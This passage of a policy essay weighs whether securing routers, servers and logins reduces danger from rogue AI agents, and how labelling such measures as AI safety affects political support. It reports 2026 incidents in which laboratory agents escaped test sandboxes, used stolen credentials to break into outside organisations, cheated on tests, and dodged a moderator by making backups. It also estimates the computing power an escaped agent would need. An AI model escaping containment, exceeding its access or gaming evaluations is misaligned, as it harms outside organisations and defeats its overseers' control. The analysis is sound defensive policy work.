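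A calmer view is that AI mostly aggravates existing weaknesses. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* said many companies could protect themselves adequately with the basics, such as controlling who can log in and fixing known flaws. The telecoms case supports this. Galvin's (2026) *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* reports that the US National Academies are more worried about the near term, which they expect to favour attackers, but that they also want a higher baseline of security across society. The basics are limited because some attackers now have AI that finds flaws nobody has reported.

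Figures on how often AI-assisted attacks succeed are scarce. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since victims are more likely to notice an attack that works.

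All of this bears on whether reducing crime alone justifies the cost of hardening. A government that expects AI to double ransomware losses can use the doubled figure in its crime calculation. It should also run the calculation without the increase, because a no-regret measure has to be worth its cost even if losses don't rise.

### Computing power

An agent that escaped from its developer's computers would need other computers to run on. Home devices are numerous, but they have very little memory.

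Suppose the agent runs on a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that a computer must have available to run the model. At 4 bits each, they take up about 525 GB. A home router might have 256 MB of memory. Even if all of it were free, the model would have to be split across about 2,050 routers.

The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the first router does its share of the calculation and passes the result to the second, and so on down the chain. If each step takes 20 milliseconds, the whole chain takes about 41 seconds. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chain must finish one token before starting the next. A 500-token answer, which is less than a page, would take nearly six hours, and a task that needed 100,000 tokens would take 47 days.

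Even these figures overstate what the routers could do. A router's own software uses much of its memory, and if only 64 MB were free, the chain would grow to about 8,200 routers and the delay to 164 seconds per token. The calculation also leaves out the routers' processing time. If each of the 2,050 routers works 99.9% of the time and there are no spares, the whole chain would work only about 13% of the time. Cleverer arrangements could shorten the chain, but the routers would have to exchange much more data over slow home connections.

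Gaming PCs are far more useful. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, which takes 20 GB. A single data-centre server with eight 80 GB AI chips has 640 GB, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported on a malicious agent that is already seeking out exposed AI systems to hijack and recruiting other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. This is probably a case of AI-assisted crime, despite the word "rogue" in the headline, because a person presumably collects the cryptocurrency.

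Hardening routers and cameras therefore does almost nothing to limit a rogue agent's computing power. Securing AI servers and powerful PCs limits it somewhat, but the agent might still rent a server with stolen money or keep running unnoticed on its developer's machines.

### Cover, footholds and disruption

Home devices are much better suited to hiding where an agent's traffic comes from. Relaying traffic takes very little memory, so an agent could use hijacked routers as residential proxies, as criminals do. Hardening would reduce the supply of vulnerable routers, but an agent doesn't need many. SocksEscort's customers did serious harm when the service had only thousands of infected routers.

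An agent may not need a hijacked device for this, and router security has no bearing on agents that misuse websites instead. OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission, according to The Express Tribune (2026), which described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. They had also taken over a German programming wiki. When a moderator began deleting its pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name beginning with ZZZ, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

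Owners also can't close every route into their own routers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that on 20 November the travel router maker GL.iNet found that an attacker had used a weakness in its cloud management service to install malware on some of its customers' devices. A better password on the router wouldn't have fixed that weakness. A company that manages many of these routers then found an older, unrelated backdoor on 49 of them, and nobody has identified how it got there.

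Ordinary hardening should help most by keeping agents from gaining footholds in networks. An agent seeking a hospital's records or a laboratory's software needs a machine on the right network, and edge devices and servers are the most likely targets. A company has a limited number of these and can secure them all. A secure firewall protects the company behind it even if other companies' firewalls stay weak, whereas securing one router does little if an agent can use other insecure ones. The agent could still use stolen passwords, deceive employees or exploit unreported flaws. A home router would matter as a foothold only occasionally, such as when its owner works remotely on an important system.

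The best argument for hardening household devices as protection against AI is that it could limit disruption. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The number of vulnerable devices matters for disruption because, if a swarm could take over all of them, halving their number would roughly halve the traffic it could send.

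Attacks have spread this fast before. In January 2003 SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program, scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes and infected almost every vulnerable machine. Healey cites an estimate that such programs caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. They spread easily because nearly all computers had the same flaws. The first reason he gives for the later improvement supports hardening by manufacturers. Under pressure from customers and policymakers, Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months and retrained its staff in secure design.

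The swarm Amodei describes could probably find new flaws for itself, so unique passwords and updates for known flaws would prevent less. Closing remote access would hold up better, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the flaw. His warning is one executive's judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and it comes from an essay calling for slower AI development. People can be too quick to suspect an AI attack. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was to blame, but investigations have pointed to ordinary technical faults.

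### What the laboratories' agents reached in 2026

This reasoning can be partly checked against several incidents this year in which AI laboratories' own agents got into outside systems. The best known happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. The models escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI says they used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they also reached an asset belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds four accounts at other public services. The login details for those accounts were already exposed.

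These were company servers and online accounts, so securing household devices would have made no difference. The published reports don't mention a firewall or VPN appliance. Better protection of credentials might have stopped part of it, but customers couldn't have installed an update for a flaw the maker didn't know about.

The Australian case involved the sort of neglect that hardening addresses. The hacked website, a public portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, was a dated legacy system. The responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The hack may be the first known of a government website by an AI agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent read some internal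 files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

An OpenAI executive later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Retiring the old system sooner would probably have prevented the break-in. Retiring old systems is hardening in the broad sense, but neither a rule on consumer devices nor an order to replace old firewalls would have covered a statistics website.

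The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions wrongly said they had no internet access, and for much of the time the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another scanned about 9,000 targets before getting into one company's internet-facing application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

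Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary server security would have helped. The benefit may have been limited, though, because the model that searched through 9,000 targets would probably have moved on to the next weak company if the one it attacked had been secure. Rules on passwords and old equipment don't deal with the remaining incident, in which a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that installs such packages to check them.

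Smaller cases follow the same pattern. OpenAI has described a test, run by the outside company Irregular, in which a model appeared to exploit a basic weakness in a real website. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, although a notice doesn't prove a break-in. TechSpot lists kinds of activity involving websites, exposed credentials and access restrictions, and doesn't mention household devices.

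On this evidence, hardening servers, web applications and login details matters most against AI agents. But these incidents are weak evidence about an agent that has truly escaped. The agents involved had computing power from the laboratories or their contractors, so they had little use for hijacked routers. Anthropic also saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. An agent cut off from its developer and trying to avoid shutdown would have more reason to use hijacked equipment.

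### How long a rule on new products takes

Even a good rule on new products protects people only as they replace their old devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027. If devices last five years and owners replace a fifth of them each year, the last devices from before that date will go out of use at the end of 2032.

The table compares that schedule with some forecasts. The earliest comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Murphy and Stone cite. Buterin and his critics count theirs from early 2025.

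| Date | Forecast | Share of EU devices bought under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Widespread autonomous attacks (*AI 2027*) | None |
| March to September 2027 | Agents capable of taking over the internet with a botnet (Amodei) | None |
| Early 2028 | Human-level AI (Buterin's critics) | Almost none |
| Early 2030 | Superintelligence, earliest date (Buterin) | About 40% |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence (Buterin's critics) | About 60% |
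| 2075 | Superintelligence, latest date (Buterin) | All |

Some makers will comply early, which would raise the first few figures. Long-lived products would lower the figures, since a washing machine bought just before the deadline could still be running in 2047. An agent could also use devices outside the EU, though makers that sell the same model worldwide may improve it in every market.

Delay in replacing devices reduces the Act's benefit against AI agents. If the danger is spread evenly from 2027 to 2036, the Act achieves roughly 65% of the benefit it would have had with every device replaced at the start, and roughly 13% if the danger all falls between 2027 and 2029. A late rule still has some value after an agent escapes, because every replaced device is one fewer for the agent to take over or keep.

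Other measures work sooner. Britain's ban on shared default passwords began in April 2024, so on the same assumptions it already covers about half of the devices in use there. An internet provider could replace its customers' unsupported routers within a year or two, and an automatic update can reach existing devices in days. If Amodei's dates are plausible, securing the equipment already in homes and offices matters more than setting rules for new products.

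### How much AI benefit to claim

The fairest way to estimate a measure's benefit against AI agents is to subtract the expected harm with the measure from the expected harm without it. Both estimates should include the hardening that would happen anyway and assume that the agent can use every route the measure leaves open.

For example, suppose 40% of home routers would be secure under a proposed rule, and existing rules would have secured half of those anyway. Suppose also that 10% of the expected harm from rogue agents depends on hijacked home routers, and that in three quarters of the cases where the rule hinders an agent, the agent does the same harm by other means. The rule would then reduce the total expected harm from rogue agents by 10% × 40% × 25% × 50%, or 0.5%. Multiplying by the 65% figure above, to allow for slow replacement, lowers this to about 0.3%.

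All of those inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Someone with Amodei's fear of a giant botnet might say that half the harm depends on home routers and that agents find another way only half the time. That raises the answer to about 3%. But if the same person also expects the danger to fall between 2027 and 2029, the slow replacement brings it back down to about 0.7%. (Whether a reduction of that size is a good use of AI safety money depends on what else the money could buy.)

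Securing 40% of home routers wouldn't necessarily cut the danger from rogue AI by 40%, though a campaigner for this rule might be tempted to claim that it would.

An honest description of the rule would read: "We expect this rule to pay for itself by reducing fraud and DDoS attacks. It would also make it slightly harder for a rogue AI agent to hide its traffic or build a botnet, mostly after 2030. We roughly estimate that it would lower the total danger from such agents by about 0.3%. The effect is small because they could still use servers, stolen passwords and unreported flaws, and because existing rules would have secured half of the routers it covers anyway."

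## Deciding whether the AI label wins political support

A rule that makes home routers more secure probably does little against rogue AI agents, but campaigners might still want to call it AI safety if the name wins votes. They could also defend it as crime prevention or national security. Each justification attracts some people and puts off others, so the choice depends on whose support the rule needs.

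### How Britain and the EU justified their laws

The UK government's official explanation of its product security law, *Policy background*, doesn't mention AI. It bases its case on past incidents. In 2016 criminals used malicious software called Mirai to hijack 300,000 devices, many still using default passwords, and disrupt websites including the BBC and Netflix. Flaws in the online service behind a children's smartwatch exposed the wearers' phone numbers and locations. Intruders reached a US casino's customer data through a connected thermometer in a fish tank. The government put the losses from such attacks at more than £1 billion a year.

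This argument was popular with respondents to the government's consultations in 2019 and 2020, though consultations attract people who already care about the subject. It did much less to persuade manufacturers to act voluntarily. When Britain published a voluntary code in October 2018, an industry body estimated that 9% of manufacturers had an adequate way to receive reports of security flaws. A year later the figure was 13%, and ministers later made the main requirements compulsory.

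The EU's Cyber Resilience Act begins with numbered paragraphs, called recitals, that explain its purpose. The first describes insecure products with patchy updates, and buyers who lack the information to choose better ones. Later recitals add that differing national rules would burden manufacturers. Of the first 57 recitals, only number 51 mentions AI, and it treats AI as one more product that has to be secure. The European Parliament adopted the law in March 2024 by 517 votes to 12, with 78 abstentions, according to its *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*.

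So a government can pass even an expensive security law without the AI label. This doesn't show that the label would have hurt, because the Commission made its case in 2022, when few politicians were talking about rogue AI agents. The ordinary argument was also slow to produce results, with Britain's rules taking effect more than seven years after Mirai.

### National security gets quicker decisions

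The US restriction on foreign-made routers needed no new law. The executive branch declared the routers an unacceptable risk to national security, and the FCC had to act. The FCC doesn't even have a say in who gets an exemption, according to Mondaq.

Defence officials are the natural audience for this justification, and companies seem reluctant to argue with it openly. In June the cable industry's main lobbying group, NCTA, asked for a waiver because of supply shortages but still endorsed the rules' aim, saying its members would be "fulfilling the rules' national security and public safety purpose" (Bode, 2026, *Cable Lobbyists Show How Trump FCC's Extortive 'Foreign Router Ban' Isn't Workable*).

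Bode is harsher, calling the restriction a shakedown and suspecting that manufacturers get exemptions in return for secret favours. He offers no evidence of this, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the government hasn't explained how it decides on exemptions. Engadget's *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* reports that other critics objected to the planned cut-off of software updates. Presenting the restriction as a security measure thus led to a fast decision by a small group of officials, and the government has been making exceptions since.

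A national security justification is also harder to use in Europe. The EU's member states are responsible for national security, as the Cyber Resilience Act acknowledges, so an EU-wide law on consumer products needs another basis.

### What followed Claude Mythos

The best test so far of whether alarm about AI makes devices more secure came in 2026. That spring, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and judged it too unsafe for public release. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations use the model to secure their own systems.

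Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argued in early June that the reaction had opened "a rare window" for policy, because politicians were paying attention, the threat was visible, the public was upset, and the companies seemed willing to cooperate. It wanted to use the window to prepare for international crises, with shared threat information, cross-border response teams and private channels between governments. It didn't propose device rules, and it doubted that middle-sized countries could prevent an AI cyber crisis through regulation.

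On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a stronger official warning. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) told business leaders that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence within months. It recommended that they disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and practise for break-ins. "These actions are not new," the agencies admitted. They also said that products should be secure by design and by default, but the statement sets no rule for device makers and provides no funding.

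The record is easiest to follow in the United States, where much happened around that time, but little of it concerned devices.

- CISA set its three-day deadline for the most dangerous software flaws, which binds only federal agencies. The Record says that the deadline depends partly on the use of AI, though the criterion is automation, which often needs no AI.
- President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to let the government test their models for 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary.
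- The government stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos and another model, Fable, abroad. It later lifted the restriction.
- The FBI published a cyber strategy in September. It urged organisations to install updates continuously, according to risk, and to stop waiting for a quarterly round, as reported by Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*.
- In December the government called on industry to harden its systems against criminals and foreign adversaries with advanced AI. The call promoted encryption that future quantum computers couldn't break, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026).

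The closest thing to a device rule came in November, when the FCC planned to propose regulations for the Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for connected products (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). The FCC hopes the label will encourage manufacturers to take cybersecurity more seriously. This is the old consumer-protection argument, which would be just as strong without Mythos.

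Government funding for cybersecurity seems to have fallen when it should have risen. Andrew Lohn and Jessica Ji wrote in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the government had cut resources to CISA and other key agencies. They said AI companies had partly filled the gap, Anthropic with Glasswing and OpenAI with Patch the Planet. Both schemes help look after important infrastructure and widely used free software, but they are unlikely to replace old home routers. Ji and Lohn add that many of the most urgent fixes "have nothing to do with AI".

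A more basic problem with using this episode to defend the AI safety label is that the official warnings were about criminals and foreign governments using AI, not about rogue agents. In August, only weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Jonathon Ellison, a director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told a security conference that "the immediate challenge is not runaway AI" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). He saw the challenge as coping with faster attacks while still running old systems.

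Other officials on the same panel thought talk of AI nightmares was a distraction, because attackers don't need AI to exploit the weaknesses many organisations already have. A week earlier, hackers linked to Iran had attacked water utilities in at least 12 American states. The AI safety label could therefore easily put off security officials, even though they want much of the same work done. Mythos gave them a better reason to do it soon, and they could explain that reason without mentioning rogue agents.

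### Why agreement produces so little

Many old systems remain in use, which is odd if officials, companies and researchers all agree that they are dangerous. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offered an explanation in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies may sell.

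Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience would work better but concede it is politically harder. It needs a legislature to pass laws and provide funds, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to improve their defences. They argue that the US government is bad at this because it has spent decades adding procedures and ways to block decisions. Restricting an AI company can be much simpler because the president can act alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry. The restriction also feels fair because the burden falls mainly on the company that created the danger.

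The export controls on Mythos and Fable fit this account well. The government imposed and dropped them quickly, and they fixed none of the flaws that Mythos could find. Kapoor and Narayanan also write that Congress and federal agencies have been slow to act even where both sides of the AI debate agree, for example on transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers.

The explanation is weaker for Britain and the EU, which both passed device laws through the ordinary process. It also fits some kinds of hardening better than others. Replacing the old firewalls in every hospital takes a separate decision and budget at each one. With a rule on new products, one legislature can place a duty on identifiable companies, so the rule shares some of the political advantages of restricting AI developers. If Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is right, product rules should be easier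 to pass than other kinds of hardening. But they are slow to take effect, which is a problem if the danger is months away.

The US administration is also reluctant to restrict AI companies. Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told the August panel that the goal was to maintain "AI dominance". He worried that trying to minimise risk could make America lose its lead, which he saw as the greatest risk, though he also wanted enough guardrails to avoid "immense danger". Cybersecurity Dive's summary was that the administration had no interest in regulating what the most advanced models can do.

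That makes "AI safety" a risky name for a router rule in Washington. Officials who associate the term with limits on AI companies might oppose a measure that doesn't limit them. The same officials seem comfortable with the word "resilience", and Alm urged infrastructure operators to assume that hackers will get in and to plan how to keep essential services running. The December call shows that this administration will talk about advanced AI when discussing how to protect American infrastructure from criminals and adversaries. But the call didn't sound like an AI safety campaign, since it included the statement that progress in AI did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

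### What experiments on framing have found

The evidence so far comes from laws and speeches, where the label's effect cannot be separated from other influences. An experiment can better isolate that effect by giving randomly chosen groups different justifications for the same policy and comparing their support. Most of the relevant research is about climate policy, where campaigners have long wondered whether to talk about health and jobs instead of global warming.

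The most optimistic result comes from *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain, Milfont and colleagues, 2015). They surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, mostly university students. Participants said whether action on climate change would improve their society in other ways, such as making it more prosperous or its people more caring. They also said how willing they were to act, for instance by voting for green politicians, and how much of a possible $150 prize they would give to an environmental group.

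Bain and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on climate change if they expected this to bring economic and scientific progress or a more caring community. These expectations were linked to willingness to act about as strongly as thinking climate change important was. The average correlations were modest (the paper plots them on a scale from 0 to 0.4), but they also held among the 908 participants who didn't believe in climate change, which is why the result encouraged campaigners. Expected reductions in pollution and disease had the weakest links to willingness to act. If that pattern applied to device hardening, "fewer crimes" might inspire people less than "a modern, reliable internet".

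But the survey didn't test any messages on people, so it can't establish that telling them about side benefits changes their minds. People who already like climate policy may simply expect more good things from it. Bain and colleagues acknowledge that the data are correlational. They also mention research suggesting that the two kinds of message may counteract each other when combined, at least among American conservatives. Telling people that hardening helps with both AI safety and crime might have the same problem.

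In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported two experiments with a combined 1,664 American participants. (Climate Home News gives 1,675 for the published version.) They randomly assigned each person a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risk, the economy, communities or health, then measured support for government policy, willingness to change personal behaviour, and willingness to take political action.

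The average effects of the texts were very weak and not statistically significant, and the same was true among climate sceptics. Some of the estimates for sceptics were fairly large, but these were negative and could easily have been due to chance. A considerable share of the sceptics supported government action on climate whichever text they had read.

A null result doesn't rule out a small effect. If each trial divided its participants evenly among four texts, there were about 200 people in each group. On a yes-or-no question, a comparison of two groups that size would miss a real difference of ten percentage points almost half the time. Bernauer and McGrath's test should have been somewhat more sensitive, because they combined several questions into each measure. So their study is good evidence against a dramatic effect from changing a paragraph, but weak evidence against a change of three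 or four points, which would matter in a close vote.

Bernauer and McGrath concluded that policymakers should keep climate risk as the main justification, because time and public attention are limited and the other arguments hadn't been shown to merit either. The equivalent advice for device hardening would be to keep cybercrime as the main justification.

### How far the climate results carry over

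Climate campaigners wanted to add ordinary benefits to a policy that people already associated with a disputed danger, whereas labelling router security as AI safety adds a disputed danger to a policy that most people find ordinary. *Motivating mitigation* (Petrovic, Madrigano and Zaval, 2014) found that conservatives were less likely to agree that air pollution is harmful when the text alluded to man-made climate change. Voters could similarly come to doubt the crime argument if they saw router security as part of a fight about AI.

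People also know much less about router security than about climate change. Bernauer and McGrath suspect that their texts failed partly because participants had already heard every argument many times. They expect framing to work better on people who know little about an issue or have weak opinions on it, and most people are in that position on firmware updates. The AI label might therefore affect opinion on hardening more than framing affected opinion on climate change, and it could raise or lower support.

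Public opinion may also matter less for a password rule than for a carbon tax. Politicians watch the polls on a carbon tax because it affects every household's bills, whereas a password rule costs buyers very little and few voters will ever hear of it. Officials, manufacturers and a handful of legislators decide what happens to it, and a survey of the general public isn't a good guide to their views.

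Research on fear in cybersecurity is closer in subject, but it measures users' security behavior rather than political support. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) reports an experiment with people whose passwords had been exposed in breaches. Those who received only a warning about the threat were more likely than a control group to say they would change the password. Those who received both the warning and instructions were more likely to actually change it. In an earlier experiment by van Bavel and colleagues using simulated online shopping, instructions worked better than threats.

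Both experiments suggest that a frightening message needs to include a practical step. A provider that warns a customer about AI-driven hackers should also say which router to replace and how. Fear itself may not be what changes people's behavior. *Investigation of the Effect of Fear and Stress on Password Choice* (2020) cites a review which found that most earlier studies of fear-based security messages never directly measured whether anyone was afraid. The results also may not apply to router owners or voters, because people in these experiments were protecting their own accounts, while an owner who replaces a router mainly protects strangers and a voter who supports a router rule doesn't have to take any practical step.

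Surveys about AI show that the AI safety label appeals to some people. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policies whose features the researchers varied. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. People who thought AI was very risky also supported regulation more. But the policies governed AI itself, in workplaces, policing and the military, and people who want strict rules for police algorithms may not want to pay more for a secure webcam.

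*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), another survey analysis, also points to a risk of division. Among people who mainly saw AI as a risk, views on regulation were more closely tied to ideology and emotion, while people who mainly saw it as an opportunity tended to judge a policy by its content. The analysis shows only which answers go together, so it can't show that an AI warning makes anyone more partisan. Still, hardening does well when people judge it by its content, because the password rule is cheap and easy to understand. Campaigners should hesitate before moving it into a debate where content matters less.

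None of these studies tested device hardening, but doing so wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could describe the same router rule to four random groups and give each a different justification: crime, national security, AI safety, or crime with a sentence about AI added. They would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 altogether, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two versions. Until somebody runs that experiment, any claim that the AI label wins or loses support for hardening is a guess.

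### Choosing what to say

The AI safety label has the weakest record of the three justifications, partly because hardly anyone has used it to argue for device hardening. A campaigner who has to decide now whether to use it could work through four steps.

1. **Name the audience.** It should be the people whose agreement the measure actually needs. For a product rule, that might be a dozen members of a consumer affairs committee and the main trade association, who will care about fraud, cost and having one rule for the whole market. For replacing an army contractor's firewalls, it is defence officials, and national security is simply the correct description. A foundation that funds AI safety is the one audience for which the AI benefit has to come first.

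2. **Lead with a benefit that the audience can check.** An internet provider can count infected customers before and after it replaces their routers. A finance ministry can compare the cost of a rule with reported fraud, although the comparison will be rough. Nobody can yet count the rogue agents that a password rule has stopped. The order of the arguments can vary between audiences, but the figures should be the same for all of them, since committee members and foundations do sometimes talk to each other.

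3. **State the AI benefit at its estimated size.** In the invented router example, the rule lowered the total danger from rogue agents by about 0.3%. "It would also help slightly against rogue AI agents" is a fair summary of that for a general audience, and the calculation should be available to anyone who asks. A measure meant to stop criminals who use AI is crime prevention, and calling it AI safety would borrow the alarm about Mythos for a different danger.

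4. **Watch for backfire.** Average support can hide it. Suppose 30% of voters worry about AI, 20% distrust warnings about AI, and the rest don't mind either way. With the crime argument alone, 70% of the worried, 50% of the distrustful and 60% of the others support a router rule, which makes 61% overall. The AI label then raises support among the worried to 80% and cuts it among the distrustful to 30%. Overall support is 60%, so the label appears harmless, but the gap between the two camps has grown from 20 points to 50. If the distrustful mostly vote for one party, the rule may not survive a change of government. Pollsters should therefore report the groups separately, and ask the same people again a few months later, when AI has dropped out of the news. Britain needed almost five years to get from its first consultation on compulsory rules to the day they took effect, and few scares last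 that long. A false alarm could end one sooner, as when officials suspected superintelligence of causing November's outages. If support falls each time the headlines move on, the campaigner should drop the AI label and go back to the crime figures.

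## Checking whether the AI label changes what gets hardened

Funders can buy the same kinds of protection for AI safety or for fighting crime, but the best purchase for one purpose may be a poor one for the other. If funders and officials come to think of hardening as AI safety, they may protect different equipment, even if the label doesn't win any votes for hardening.

### Eight measures ranked for both purposes

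The table ranks eight measures by how much an extra dollar spent on each would probably reduce present-day crime, and separately by how much it would probably reduce the danger from rogue AI agents. A rank of 1 is best. The ranks are judgements, not measurements. Login security here means requiring a second proof of identity and cancelling leaked passwords. A package registry is an online library from which programmers download ready-made code.

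| What to harden | Crime rank (judgement) | Reason | AI rank (judgement) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login security | 1 | Stolen passwords start many break-ins, and the remedy is cheap | 3 | Laboratories' agents used stolen or exposed logins in 2026 |
| Company VPN appliances | 2 | Ransomware gangs often get in this way | 6 | An agent could enter a particular network this way, but it has other routes |
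| Hospital and utility networks | 3 | Attacks hurt patients and customers who can't protect themselves | 5 | Disruption would do great harm here, but securing them doesn't contain an agent |
| Home routers | 4 | Criminals rent them out as proxies, and internet providers can replace them in bulk | 7 | They hide an agent's traffic well, but it needs only a few |
| TV boxes and cameras | 5 | They fill the biggest botnets, but many boxes arrive infected | 8 | They have too little memory to run a model and are mainly useful for floods of traffic |
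| Software package registries | 6 | One malicious package can reach many companies, but most criminals use simpler methods | 4 | A laboratory's model has already published a malicious package that ran on real systems |
| Cloud accounts with AI chips | 7 | Thieves mostly run up the owner's bill, for instance by mining cryptocurrency | 2 | A single server can run a large model |
| AI laboratories' own systems | 8 | There are few laboratories, and most crime happens elsewhere | 1 | The most capable agents run here, so an escape would probably start here |

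The top two crime ranks have the best support. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to break-ins for a living, wrote that break-ins usually start with misused logins or unpatched edge devices. The crime rank for accounts with AI chips is much less certain because it rests mainly on reasoning about what thieves want. The rows also overlap, since a hospital has its own logins and VPN appliances.

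A rank correlation is a simple way to compare the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these eight measures it is −0.43, so on this list the measures that do well against crime tend to do worse against AI agents. (Swapping two neighbours in either order would change the figure by at most 0.17.)

Most of the disagreement comes from AI laboratories and accounts with AI chips. Without those two rows, the correlation is 0.37. A funder who considers only equipment that most companies and households own would therefore find that the two aims go together fairly well, but would miss the two best options for reducing AI risk.

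### Why one measure is rarely best for both

Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) describes the general problem. Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this convergence surprising because one option is unlikely to be best for both goals, and suspicious because Oliver's love of opera is a more likely explanation for his claim.

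Oliver could be wrong even if the two aims are related. Lewis suggests plotting every option on a chart, with its value for one aim on the horizontal axis and its value for the other on the vertical axis. If the aims are loosely correlated, the points roughly form an ellipse, and the point furthest to the right usually isn't the highest. One reason is that pushing one aim to the limit starts to sacrifice the other, just as a sprinter and a discus thrower need different training. The other reason is chance. Suppose there are 100 possible hardening measures, and the best one against crime is ten times as likely as the average measure to be the best against AI agents. It still has only a 10% chance of being the best against AI agents, because the average measure has a 1% chance.

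Lewis gives three conditions that make a double winner less surprising: few options to choose from, a close correlation between the aims, and a few options that are far better than the rest. The correlation is probably close for AI-assisted crime, because criminals with AI exploit mostly the same weaknesses as criminals without it. So it isn't suspicious that the Five Eyes agencies answered that threat with familiar advice. A rogue agent is different because it may need things that few criminals want, such as a computer that can run a very large model.

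Lewis's argument doesn't affect the claim that hardening is worth doing for crime alone, since that involves only one aim. It also does little to weaken the claim that hardening lowers AI risk, since that requires only some reduction. Lewis himself thinks the best option for one cause is "pretty likely" to be "pretty good" for another.

The claim that hardening is a good use of AI safety effort is harder to support, because a measure must also reduce AI risk more than the alternatives would. The claim may still be true of particular measures. By the ranks above, the best candidates are AI laboratories and accounts with AI chips, followed by logins and package registries, and the weakest are home devices.

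Lewis also describes how people usually defend a suspicious convergence. They point out that their favourite option does some good for the new aim and that working on the new aim directly would be very speculative, but they don't check whether their own option's effect on that aim is any less speculative. Someone who has campaigned for secure routers for ten years fits this pattern if they then hear about rogue agents and conclude that secure routers are the best answer. As Lewis says, that doesn't make the campaigner wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the missing comparison.

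### AI money spent on ordinary security

AI safety funders risk paying for security that governments and companies should have paid for anyway. In the largest recent example of AI money going to ordinary security, OpenAI committed $1 billion on 3 September 2026 to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a programme for water systems, electricity suppliers, local governments, regional banks and other organisations that provide essential services. These organisations can use OpenAI's models to review old code, find flaws, and develop and test fixes.

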